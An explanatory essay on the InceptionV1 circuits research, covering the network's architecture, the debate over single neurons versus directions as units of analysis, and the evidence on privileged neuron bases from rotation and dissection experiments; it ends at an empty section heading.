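# Single neurons as the unit of analysis in the InceptionV1 circuits work

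## What is a neuron in InceptionV1, and who set out to study them one by one?

InceptionV1 is an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including breeds of dog, boats and kitchenware. Google researchers built it for an image-recognition contest in 2014. Between 2017 and early 2021, a small group of researchers, first at Google and then at OpenAI, tried to work out what its internal parts do, largely one neuron at a time, and published the results in the online journal Distill. Their approach assumed that a single neuron is a sensible thing to explain, which many in the field doubted.

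### The network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) named the network GoogLeNet in homage to the older LeNet 5. The Distill articles call it both InceptionV1 and GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. Its top-five error rate, the share of images for which the true category was missing from its top five answers, was 6.67%. A single network with a single crop had an error rate of 10.07%. The Distill articles study a single network.

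An image enters as red, green and blue values on a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, and each layer turns one grid of numbers into another. To compute one output number, a layer multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the previous grid by a set of weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias. If the result is negative, it becomes zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For neuron $k$ at position $(x,y)$ the whole operation is

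$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Bigl(0,\;b_k+\sum_j\sum_{u,v}W_{kj}(u,v)\,h_j(x+u,\,y+v)\Bigr)$$

where $h_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $W_{kj}(u,v)$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$ at offset $(u,v)$, and $b_k$ is the bias. The sum before the ReLU is the pre-activation, and the number after it is the activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

The layer is a convolution because its weights do not depend on $x$ and $y$, so the same detector runs at every position. A convolutional network therefore mostly has no need to relearn a filter for each place in the image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a fully connected network, which lacks this constraint, learns variants of the same few filters over and over for different places.

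The first three layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, are ordinary convolutions. The next nine, mixed3a to mixed5b, are "Inception modules", each of which runs four branches in parallel on the same input. One branch is a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the neurons at a single position. Two others use 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 patches. The fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies a 1 × 1 convolution. The module then concatenates the four sets of outputs. In mixed3b, the branches have 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, for a total of 480.

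| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

These sizes, from Szegedy and colleagues, add up to 5,808 neurons, of which 1,056 are in the first five layers. The front page of the circuits series on Distill gives the total as around 10,000. That figure probably includes the 1,472 neurons in the modules' bottlenecks and the roughly 2,300 in two auxiliary classifiers, which are small side networks used only during training.

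The bottlenecks make the weights harder to interpret. A 5 × 5 convolution over many inputs takes a lot of computation, so the designers put a 1 × 1 convolution in front of it to reduce the number of channels. In mixed3b, the 256 inputs are reduced to 32 before the 5 × 5 convolution produces its 96 outputs. This takes about 85,000 weights, where a direct connection would take about 614,000. As a result, no single weight connects a neuron in mixed3a to a neuron in this branch of mixed3b. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as the connection, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between.

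InceptionV1's layers respond to different things at different depths. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made images for the neurons of mixed3a to mixed5b by adjusting pixels until the chosen neuron responded strongly. According to its appendix notes, the images show local textures in the mixed3 layers, the first parts of objects in mixed4a, and wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes in mixed4c. From mixed4d onward, some neurons react to several unrelated things. In mixed5b, the images are mostly "nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to match particularly meaningful ideas. So as early as 2017, the case for studying single neurons looked much stronger in some layers than in others.

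### Neurons, channels and directions

The activations of one layer for one image form a three-dimensional block. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) call it a cube in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third runs over the channels, which are the layer's different detectors. The cube for mixed4d holds 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 numbers.

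In a layer's activations, a single cell is one detector at one position, a flat sheet is one detector at all positions, and a column is every detector at one position. The early articles reserve "neuron" for the single cell and call the sheet a "channel". By the time of *Zoom In*, "neuron" usually meant the whole channel, and in that sense InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons rather than millions. The wider sense is reasonable because all the cells in a channel share one set of weights, so the network learns each channel's detector once and applies it at every position.

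The label 3b:379 gives the layer and the channel number, here neuron 379 of mixed3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose this neuron for their most laborious experiments in *Curve Detectors*. If the branches follow the order given above, it is in the 5 × 5 branch, after a bottleneck. That agrees with *Zoom In*, where the weights into this layer's curve detectors form 5 × 5 grids.

A column of the cube is an activation vector. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, A and B, which output 3 and 4 at some position. The activation vector there is (3, 4), a point on a plane whose axes are A and B. A direction on this plane assigns a weight to each neuron, and the weighted outputs are added together. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the output of A alone, and (0, 1) gives 4, the output of B alone. These two are the basis directions, and each corresponds to a single neuron. The direction (0.6,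 0.8) mixes the two neurons and gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Another mixture, (0.8, −0.6), gives 0 although both neurons are firing.

Any direction can therefore serve as a detector whose value varies from image to image. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 basis directions and infinitely many others. Studying the network neuron by neuron assumes that the basis directions are the ones worth naming.

### Attribution

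Once neurons have labels, the next step is to estimate how much each one contributes to what happens later in the network. This is called attribution.

The calculation is simple between adjacent layers because a pre-activation is a weighted sum, to which each earlier neuron contributes its activation times the weight. Suppose A and B, with activations still at 3 and 4, feed a later neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. A contributes +6 and B contributes −4, which add up with the bias to exactly the pre-activation of 1. Cammarata and colleagues use this method to find out which neurons in mixed3a made 3b:379 fire on a given image, and they treat the relation between the two layers as linear. This is an approximation for a neuron behind a bottleneck, because it ignores the ReLU that *Zoom In* mentions.

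Attribution to the network's final output has to pass through many layers. The Distill articles use activation times gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which a class's score (its "logit") would rise if the activation rose slightly. For an activation vector $h$ and a class $c$, the formula is $h\cdot\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$. This treats the slope as constant all the way down to zero activation, so it can be wrong when the slope changes. Suppose a score equals A − 2 when the activation A is above 2, and zero otherwise. At A = 3 the slope is 1, so the formula credits A with 3 points, but switching A off would lower the score by only 1, from 1 to 0.

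*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this weakness. It cites work showing that many attribution methods are unreliable, and it smooths the gradients of the max-pooling steps because the raw ones are noisy. It treats attribution between adjacent layers as well founded. For longer distances, it relies on the researchers' experience that results for high-level features are fairly consistent, which is much weaker evidence. The last module, mixed5b, is an exception because only averaging and a linear layer separate it from the class scores.

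### The articles and the people

*Feature Visualization* came out on 7 November 2017. Its experiments ran on code by Alexander Mordvintsev, which he, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert turned into a public library, Lucid. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on 6 March 2018 and combined the optimised images with attribution and with methods for grouping neurons. It also explains the choice of GoogLeNet, whose neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". The researchers did not know why. InceptionV1 was thus a favourable case, so success with it is weaker evidence about other networks than success with a randomly chosen network would be.

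The third article, from 6 March 2019, studied combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million images through the network, took one activation vector from each, and mapped the combinations that occur. They argued that the network rarely uses neurons in isolation. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, because a reader learns more about what English can express from words than from letters. Olah and Schubert were co-authors, so the group was never committed to single neurons alone.

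In 2018, Olah started trying to explain neurons by their weights, and in the middle of that year he noticed that the curve detectors form a family whose members respond to the same shape at different angles. Gabriel Goh worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons. Nick Cammarata then worked on larger circuits (sets of features together with the weights that connect them) and studied the curve detectors in detail, while Schubert analysed another family, the high-low frequency detectors. Olah presented the main ideas in a keynote talk in 2019.

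*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020, by Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all by then at OpenAI. It opened the "Circuits thread", a series of short articles that Distill described as early-stage exploratory research, with room for critical commentary and an open discussion channel. An overview of the neurons in the first five layers followed that year, then *Curve Detectors*, and on 8 December the article on equivariance (rotated, recoloured or otherwise transformed copies of one feature). Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described fifteen neurons of mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, published on 27 January. Three days later, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explained how the network builds its curve detectors and rebuilt them by hand. Much of the research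 on curves is older than these dates suggest, because the team began writing a single paper and only later split it up.

### The disagreement

On the front page of the series, the organisers frame their aim as a question: what if one were to "simply go through the model, neuron by neuron" and try to understand each one and its connections? They thought a group could manage this, even with ten thousand neurons.

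They were responding to a dispute over whether neurons in the hidden layers, those between input and output, track anything a person can name. Training rewards correct categories and doesn't directly reward a neuron for responding to curves. Still, a number of papers had reported neurons that detect eyes, heads and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also list a growing sceptical literature. Some of it suggests that image networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns invisible to people. Other papers argue that interpretable neurons matter less to a network than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers have misread neurons that seemed clear.

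A neuron that fires for dogs might detect dogs or a fur texture that usually comes with dogs, and part of the trouble was that people on both sides often lacked the vocabulary to say precisely which they meant. *Curve Detectors* studies an intermediate case. Almost everyone accepts that early neurons detect edges, and many doubt that later ones detect ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw to specification.

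Cammarata and colleagues wrote that if every neuron had a meaning and the connections between neurons made sense, it would become possible to reverse-engineer whole networks. They already knew that not every neuron has a meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a later study of the same network, calls neurons with several unrelated meanings a significant barrier to the original project.

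Close study was also slow, and the team spent months on the ten curve detectors of mixed3b after expecting to spend a week. Cammarata and colleagues answer that such depth is optional, because the main function of a family is usually clear at a glance from an optimised image and a set of real images that excite the neuron. Most labels in InceptionV1 rest on roughly this kind of inspection, and the team studied only a few families nearly as closely as the curve detectors.

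## What did "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" claim?

The quoted sentence opens Claim 1 of *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah and colleagues published in March 2020. The rest of Claim 1 is that features correspond to directions, and that researchers can study them rigorously and understand them. *Zoom In* makes two more claims that build on this one, so all three depend on what a feature is. Claim 2 is that features and the weights between them form circuits, which people can also understand. Claim 3 is that similar features and circuits form in other networks.

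### The glossary

The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which means any rule that turns an image into a single number. Average brightness is one such rule, and so is the number of dog ears minus the number of wheels. The glossary then narrows the term: the features of a neural network are directions, and often just individual neurons. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector that an image patch $x$ produces in a layer, the feature for a direction $v$ is

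$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)=\sum_k v_k\,a_k(x)$$

This definition doesn't require a feature to mean anything, so even a random direction satisfies it. Other entries classify features by what they respond to. A meaningful feature "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear, though perhaps noisily. A pure feature responds to only one latent variable, meaning one underlying fact about the scene, such as whether it contains a dog. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated latent variables. The essay's example is neuron 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

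Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether the things it responds to are "unrelated". Another neuron in InceptionV1 fires for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and Olah and colleagues count these as two cases of one thing. They call any feature with several cases "multifaceted", so the dog-head neuron and 4e:55 are both multifaceted, but only 4e:55 is polysemantic. The glossary gives no test for which cases belong together, so a person has to decide. "Articulable" has a similar weakness because it depends on people's vocabulary. The high-low frequency detectors confused the team at first and seemed simple only after someone found a description for them.

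The word "feature" also has two meanings, which the glossary does not separate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, the part of the network that represents something, from the content, the thing it represents. A "curve feature" can mean neuron 3b:379 (the vehicle) or the presence of a curve in the picture (the content). Claim 1 is about vehicles, but people identify them by their content.

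### Directions in the claim, neurons in the work

Claim 1 names features as the fundamental unit, but the unit the team used every day was the individual neuron. In a footnote to the claim, Olah and colleagues write, "Often, we find it most helpful to talk about individual neurons", and add that other combinations are sometimes more useful, especially when neurons are polysemantic. They make the same qualification in the main text, where they write that after thousands of hours of study they believe neurons (or in some cases other directions) are typically understandable.

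The three examples under Claim 1 are all neurons or families of neurons. Only one feature that the paper discusses at any length ever lacks a neuron of its own. One layer detects cars with a single neuron, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which the paper calls superposition.

A researcher can check each neuron in a layer, but the essay gives no procedure for finding the directions that correspond to features. The claim about directions is safer because an unintelligible neuron does not refute it, but it gives a researcher much less guidance on what to examine.

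### Four theses

Claim 1 and the work around it involve four theses, which need different evidence:

- Some neurons are meaningful.
- Most neurons are meaningful.
- Neurons are the best basis for describing a layer.
- Networks consist of features, whichever directions those turn out to be.

Olah and colleagues plainly assert that some neurons are meaningful, and one well-studied neuron would be enough to prove it. To refute it, a critic would have to go through the supposed examples one by one and show that each neuron tracks something else.

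They also claim, a little more cautiously, that most neurons are meaningful. They call understandable neurons "the typical case", citing their own experience but giving no count of successes and failures. A random sample in which most neurons could not be described would count against this claim. The choice of layers to sample matters, because about 55% of InceptionV1's neurons are in mixed4d and later, where *Feature Visualization* found polysemantic neurons. Only 18% are in the first five layers, which contain both the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors. Most neurons are therefore in layers that supplied few of the best-studied examples.

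The group worked as if neurons were the best basis but did not claim that they were, and the footnote denies it as a general rule. Labelling a layer neuron by neuron and then reading the weights between the labelled neurons still relies on something close to that thesis. The thesis would be false if another set of directions had clearer meanings or gave a simpler account of the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a new set of directions from a layer's activations, can find features that are more interpretable than individual neurons. Neurons could be a worse basis than such features and still be much better than directions picked at random.

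The headline of Claim 1 is that networks consist of features. Polysemantic neurons, however many there are, would not refute this thesis, because the real features might lie along other directions. A mechanism that nobody could usefully describe in terms of directions would count against it. In the discussion below the online post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author accepts this test and remarks that people commonly rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer. One reader replied that the neuron layers inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, might already be a straightforward counterexample.

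Another problem with the claim is that the features sparse autoencoders find are not the only way to decompose a network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out. If two different sets of directions describe a layer equally well, calling either set fundamental requires a further argument.

### The seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues use the curve detectors to show what they mean by rigorous study, and give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. First, optimising an image to excite one of the neurons reliably produces curves, and this link is causal because the optimiser added everything in the image to raise the activation. Second, the photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle, while those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted ones. Third, the neuron fires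 for synthetic curves near its preferred angle, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Fourth, when they rotate a photograph that excites one detector, that detector's response fades as the next one's begins, and together the detectors cover all orientations. The last three arguments come from the weights. Fifth, the weights leading into the neuron can be read as a procedure for detecting curves. Sixth, the later neurons that use its output detect things like circles and spirals. Seventh, a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original.

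They conclude only that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron has its own preferred angle, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak. They do not rule out a rare second kind of stimulus, and they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They think the arguments together meet the standards of neuroscience, where several of the methods originated. None of the arguments is specific to curves, but some of the methods take a lot of effort to apply to something as complex as a dog head. In such cases, they consider an optimised image together with real examples to be quite strong evidence already.

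All seven arguments test whether a given neuron's label is correct. None uses a random sample of neurons or compares a neuron with other directions in its layer. Even if all seven succeeded for the curve detectors, they would prove only that some neurons are meaningful, not that most are or that neurons are the best basis.

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. He calls Olah and his co-authors perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units represent human concepts, and he judges the evidence for that view very weak because the units often fail both conditions. He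 describes their case as resting on optimised images of many neurons, which is too narrow a description for the curve detectors but roughly right for most other neurons in InceptionV1. The essay has more difficulty meeting his second condition. Its evidence on how the network uses curve detectors comes from reading weights, and none of its seven arguments involves switching a neuron off to see what changes in the output.

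### The comparison with cells

Olah and colleagues call their three claims speculative and compare them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues use the comparison to justify stating a strong version of an idea before anyone knows whether it is true.

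It also serves to defend qualitative work. Olah and colleagues recount that microscopes had made little impact as a scientific tool for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. His discovery involved almost no measurement, and they suggest that people who study neural networks need not be ashamed of similar findings. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory research, but it is not evidence that features exist. Unlike a cell, which has a membrane that anyone with a good enough microscope can see, a direction has no boundary separating it from its neighbours.

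Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah and Carter, return to the comparison with cells in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a language model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms. In a note they warn against taking the comparison too literally, because cells are well defined while their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

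The 2020 claims are also both empirical, about what networks are like, and normative, about how it is useful to understand them. Looking for features might be the most productive way to study a network even if features explain only part of what it does. A neuron that nobody can explain is therefore evidence against the empirical claim but does little to weaken the normative one. Olah and colleagues propose a test of the empirical claim, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They accept that such predictions cover only a tiny part of a network's behaviour.

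### Early doubts and later definitions

Some early readers liked the claims because they were concrete enough to test. Others doubted that understanding the parts would add up to understanding the whole. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, squares on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. It is easy to predict a single square one step ahead, but there is no easy way to predict the grid after a million steps. The usual answer was that a trained network, unlike a random grid, reflects the structure of the world it learned from. Another worry was that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% did something important. One proposed check was to rebuild the network from the understood part alone and measure how much worse it performed.

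The researchers kept revising their definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-wrote, considers three definitions and finds none fully satisfactory. The first, any function of the input, counts "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as features, though they look like mixtures of two. The second, a property that people understand, excludes whatever they do not understand yet, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding network might rely on. The third, which the paper adopts, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper admits that this is slightly circular. This definition keeps the neuron as the ideal but allows for many features in real networks that have no neuron of their own.

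They also gave a precise form to the difference between directions and neurons. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and a strength $x_i$, and the activation vector is the sum $\sum_i x_iW_i$. The representation is "basis-aligned" if every $W_i$ points along a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents curves along (1, 0) and fur along (0.6, 0.8). A curve of strength 2 and fur of strength 5 then give

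$$2\,(1,0)+5\,(0.6,0.8)=(5,4)$$

Neuron A outputs 5, of which 2 comes from the curve and 3 from the fur, so it looks polysemantic. Yet a later layer can recover both features exactly, the fur as B/0.8 = 5 and the curve as A − 0.75 × B = 2. The claim that the network consists of features therefore holds in this layer, even though neurons are not the best basis for describing it. Elhage and colleagues expect that representations can widely be decomposed into features that correspond to directions, but that these directions only sometimes line up with individual neurons.

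In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the 2022 account had confused two ideas, that a feature is one-dimensional and that features add and scale linearly. He now cared mainly about linearity and allowed for features with several dimensions, which the 2020 glossary had excluded by calling features "scalar". For instance, if a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week may be better described as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones. If linearity failed, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board".

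By then, the group no longer used the neuron as its working unit in research on language models. Lindsey and colleagues describe the neurons of such models as typically polysemantic and replace them with 30 million learned features. Other papers use the word "feature" even more broadly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among its current meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies it to any geometric structure in a network's activations that corresponds to a human concept, and predicts that strengthening or suppressing the structure will change the associated behaviour.

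Anthropic's interpretability team took the normative half of Claim 1 furthest, but even that half now guides its work less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved substantially towards work with a nearer-term use in safety, and towards descriptions at other levels of abstraction.

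## Why should single neurons mean more than other directions in a layer?

The ReLU is the theoretical reason to expect single neurons to mean more than other directions, because it acts on each neuron separately. Without it, the neurons would have no special mathematical status in a layer, and researchers could just as well study any other set of directions.

### What the ReLU changes

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no ReLU, which *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses as an example. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is the input and $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights of the two layers. Let $Q$ be a rotation, which turns all activation vectors together and preserves every length and angle. An engineer could rotate the output of the first layer and build the reverse rotation, $Q^{\top}$, into the weights of the second:

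$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{\top})(QW_1)x$$

Both networks compute the same function, but each neuron in the rotated one is a mixture of the original neurons. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't favor either one. If a neuron in such a network detected only curves, that would be an accident.

A ReLU between the layers removes this freedom. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations of (1, −1). Rotating this vector by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the ReLU comes first, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Because the order matters, the second layer can no longer undo a rotation of the first. The only linear changes it can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron by a positive number, and neither mixes neurons. Max pooling also works on each neuron separately, so the pooling branches of InceptionV1 further limit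 which rotations can be undone.

Elhage and colleagues call a set of directions that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. In their account, such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. An untrained network has the same ReLUs, but nobody expects its neurons to mean anything. A neuron with a ReLU can also be polysemantic, and the next layer can still use features represented by combinations of neurons.

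### When features should line up with neurons

The argument therefore also needs a claim about what training favours. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) shows mathematically that neurons come to respond to single factors when activations cannot be negative and large activations are penalised.

For example, suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent curves and fur, each of which is present in half of all images, independently of the other. With one neuron for each, the activation vector is (1, 0) for a curve, (0, 1) for fur, (1, 1) for both and (0, 0) for neither. If the penalty is the sum of the squared activations, it averages 1. Rotating this code by 45 degrees does not change the penalty, but fur alone becomes (−0.71, 0.71), which a ReLU layer cannot output because the first value is negative. The layer would have to add 0.71 to the first neuron's value on every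 image, which would raise the average penalty from 1 with dedicated neurons to 1.5.

This only works because fur sometimes appears without a curve. If fur always appeared with a curve, the rotated code would contain no negative numbers and would use no more energy than the original. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) proves more generally that if the activation vectors are spread out widely enough, any rotation that keeps them all non-negative only reorders the neurons.

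*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that under similar conditions each neuron encodes exactly one underlying variable if the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables. InceptionV1 probably doesn't meet this condition, because a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts that a network may need for complex scenes (Fong and Vedaldi 2018, *Net2Vec*). In small artificial networks, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the number of neurons with a single meaning grew with the size of the layer, and that a large fraction of neurons had a single meaning even before neurons outnumbered features. The theory thus suggests that only some features in a network like InceptionV1 will line up with neurons.

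### Neurons against random directions

Christian Szegedy, who led the work on GoogLeNet, had tested the idea that single neurons mean more than other directions a year earlier and concluded against it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched held-out images for those that most excited a given neuron, then did the same for random directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$, the first search maximises $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is the basis direction of neuron $i$, and the second maximises $\phi(x)\cdot v$ for a random $v$.

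Szegedy and his co-authors first tested a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The digits that most excited one neuron shared a diagonal straight stroke, while those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They concluded that there was "no distinction" between neurons and random combinations, and that the meaning was in the space of activations as a whole. They judged this by eye from a few rows of images, without a score that could have revealed a difference in degree.

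Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marks the regions where it does so. It then compares the marked regions $M_k$ of neuron $k$ with the labelled regions $L_c$ of concept $c$ over the whole dataset:

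$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. The score for a layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

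The rotation experiment used the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Bau and his co-authors applied a random rotation to the activation vectors and scored the 256 new directions as if they were neurons. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere in the space, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

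Rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, by retraining the layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it. They also repeated the complete rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, though by less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with.

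The count depends on the Broden vocabulary. A neuron that responds to something missing from that vocabulary gets a low score or the wrong label, as happened with some units of InceptionV1. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only 37% in its first. The rotation experiment used the layer where the labels are most reliable, so it is weaker evidence about early layers, such as the one containing the curve detectors.

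The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Szegedy's team looked only at the few images that scored highest along a direction. Images with similar activation vectors tend to look alike, so the highest scorers will often share something visible even if the direction has no special role. The Network Dissection score covers every labelled image and penalises a direction both for missing a concept and for responding to other things. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated direction looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset the direction matched heads less well than the best single neuron did. Szegedy's team acknowledged that their method does not explain how a network behaves on the remaining images.

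For InceptionV1 itself, the evidence is less formal. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. It gives no figures for either rate, and its authors hand-picked the random directions it shows. Some deliberate combinations of neurons also made sense. For instance, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. The authors wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions in general.

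Another way to test the neuron basis, without labels, is to check whether two networks trained from different random starting weights learn the same neurons. If neurons were arbitrary directions, there would be no reason to expect this. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared such pairs of ResNet20, a small image classifier, by matching the neurons of one with those of the other. The neurons matched significantly better before one network was randomly rotated than after, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation increased. This supports the neuron basis without relying on anyone's idea of what is meaningful, although the matching neurons could still be ones that nobody can interpret.

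### Is the ReLU the cause?

If the ReLU explains these results, layers without it should behave differently. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the Network Dissection count under rotation to ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and to two networks with no activation function at the corresponding point. It concludes that theory justifies focusing on individual neurons only in layers with certain activation functions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the role of the activation function more directly by using new functions that single out directions other than the neurons, and the activation vectors clustered around those directions instead.

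However, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately is not enough to make most neurons specialise. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Both act on each neuron separately. For two tasks with nothing in common, 74% of the neurons specialised in one or the other with softplus, but only 30% did with tanh.

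The researchers then switched off the neurons assigned to each task and scored how selectively this damaged that task. The score was 0.59 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh. After a learned rotation of the tanh network, switching off groups of the new directions gave a score of 0.37, so the tanh network also partly separated the two tasks, but not into individual neurons. This fits the theory that non-negative activations in particular favour dedicated neurons. It also gives some support to studying single neurons in InceptionV1's ReLU layers, though the networks tested were much smaller than InceptionV1 and trained on simpler tasks.

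Training and layer width matter as well. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, to an AlexNet, it had significantly fewer detectors, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. When they made the last convolutional layer three times as wide, accuracy hardly changed but many more concepts had detectors, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons forces features to share them. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, did not add significantly more.

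*What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the ReLU is not the whole explanation. Robinson and Bonner used the activations of image networks to predict brain scans of a person looking at photographs, and measured how much the predictions depended on a few neurons. In some transformers, the predictions depended much more on a few neurons than on a few random directions, even though the layers studied had no activation function at their output. This dependence also differed between networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the cause may be the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Common optimisers such as Adam scale the adjustment of each weight separately, so, like the ReLU, they treat the neuron basis differently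 from a rotated one. Google's team trained GoogLeNet with an older method that lacks this scaling, so this explanation probably does not apply to InceptionV1.

Some evidence also suggests that the preferred directions help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 convolutional networks to classify small images. They rewarded some networks for matching the neurons of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, rewarding networks for avoiding certain neurons may simply have made training harder.

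### Neurons against learned directions

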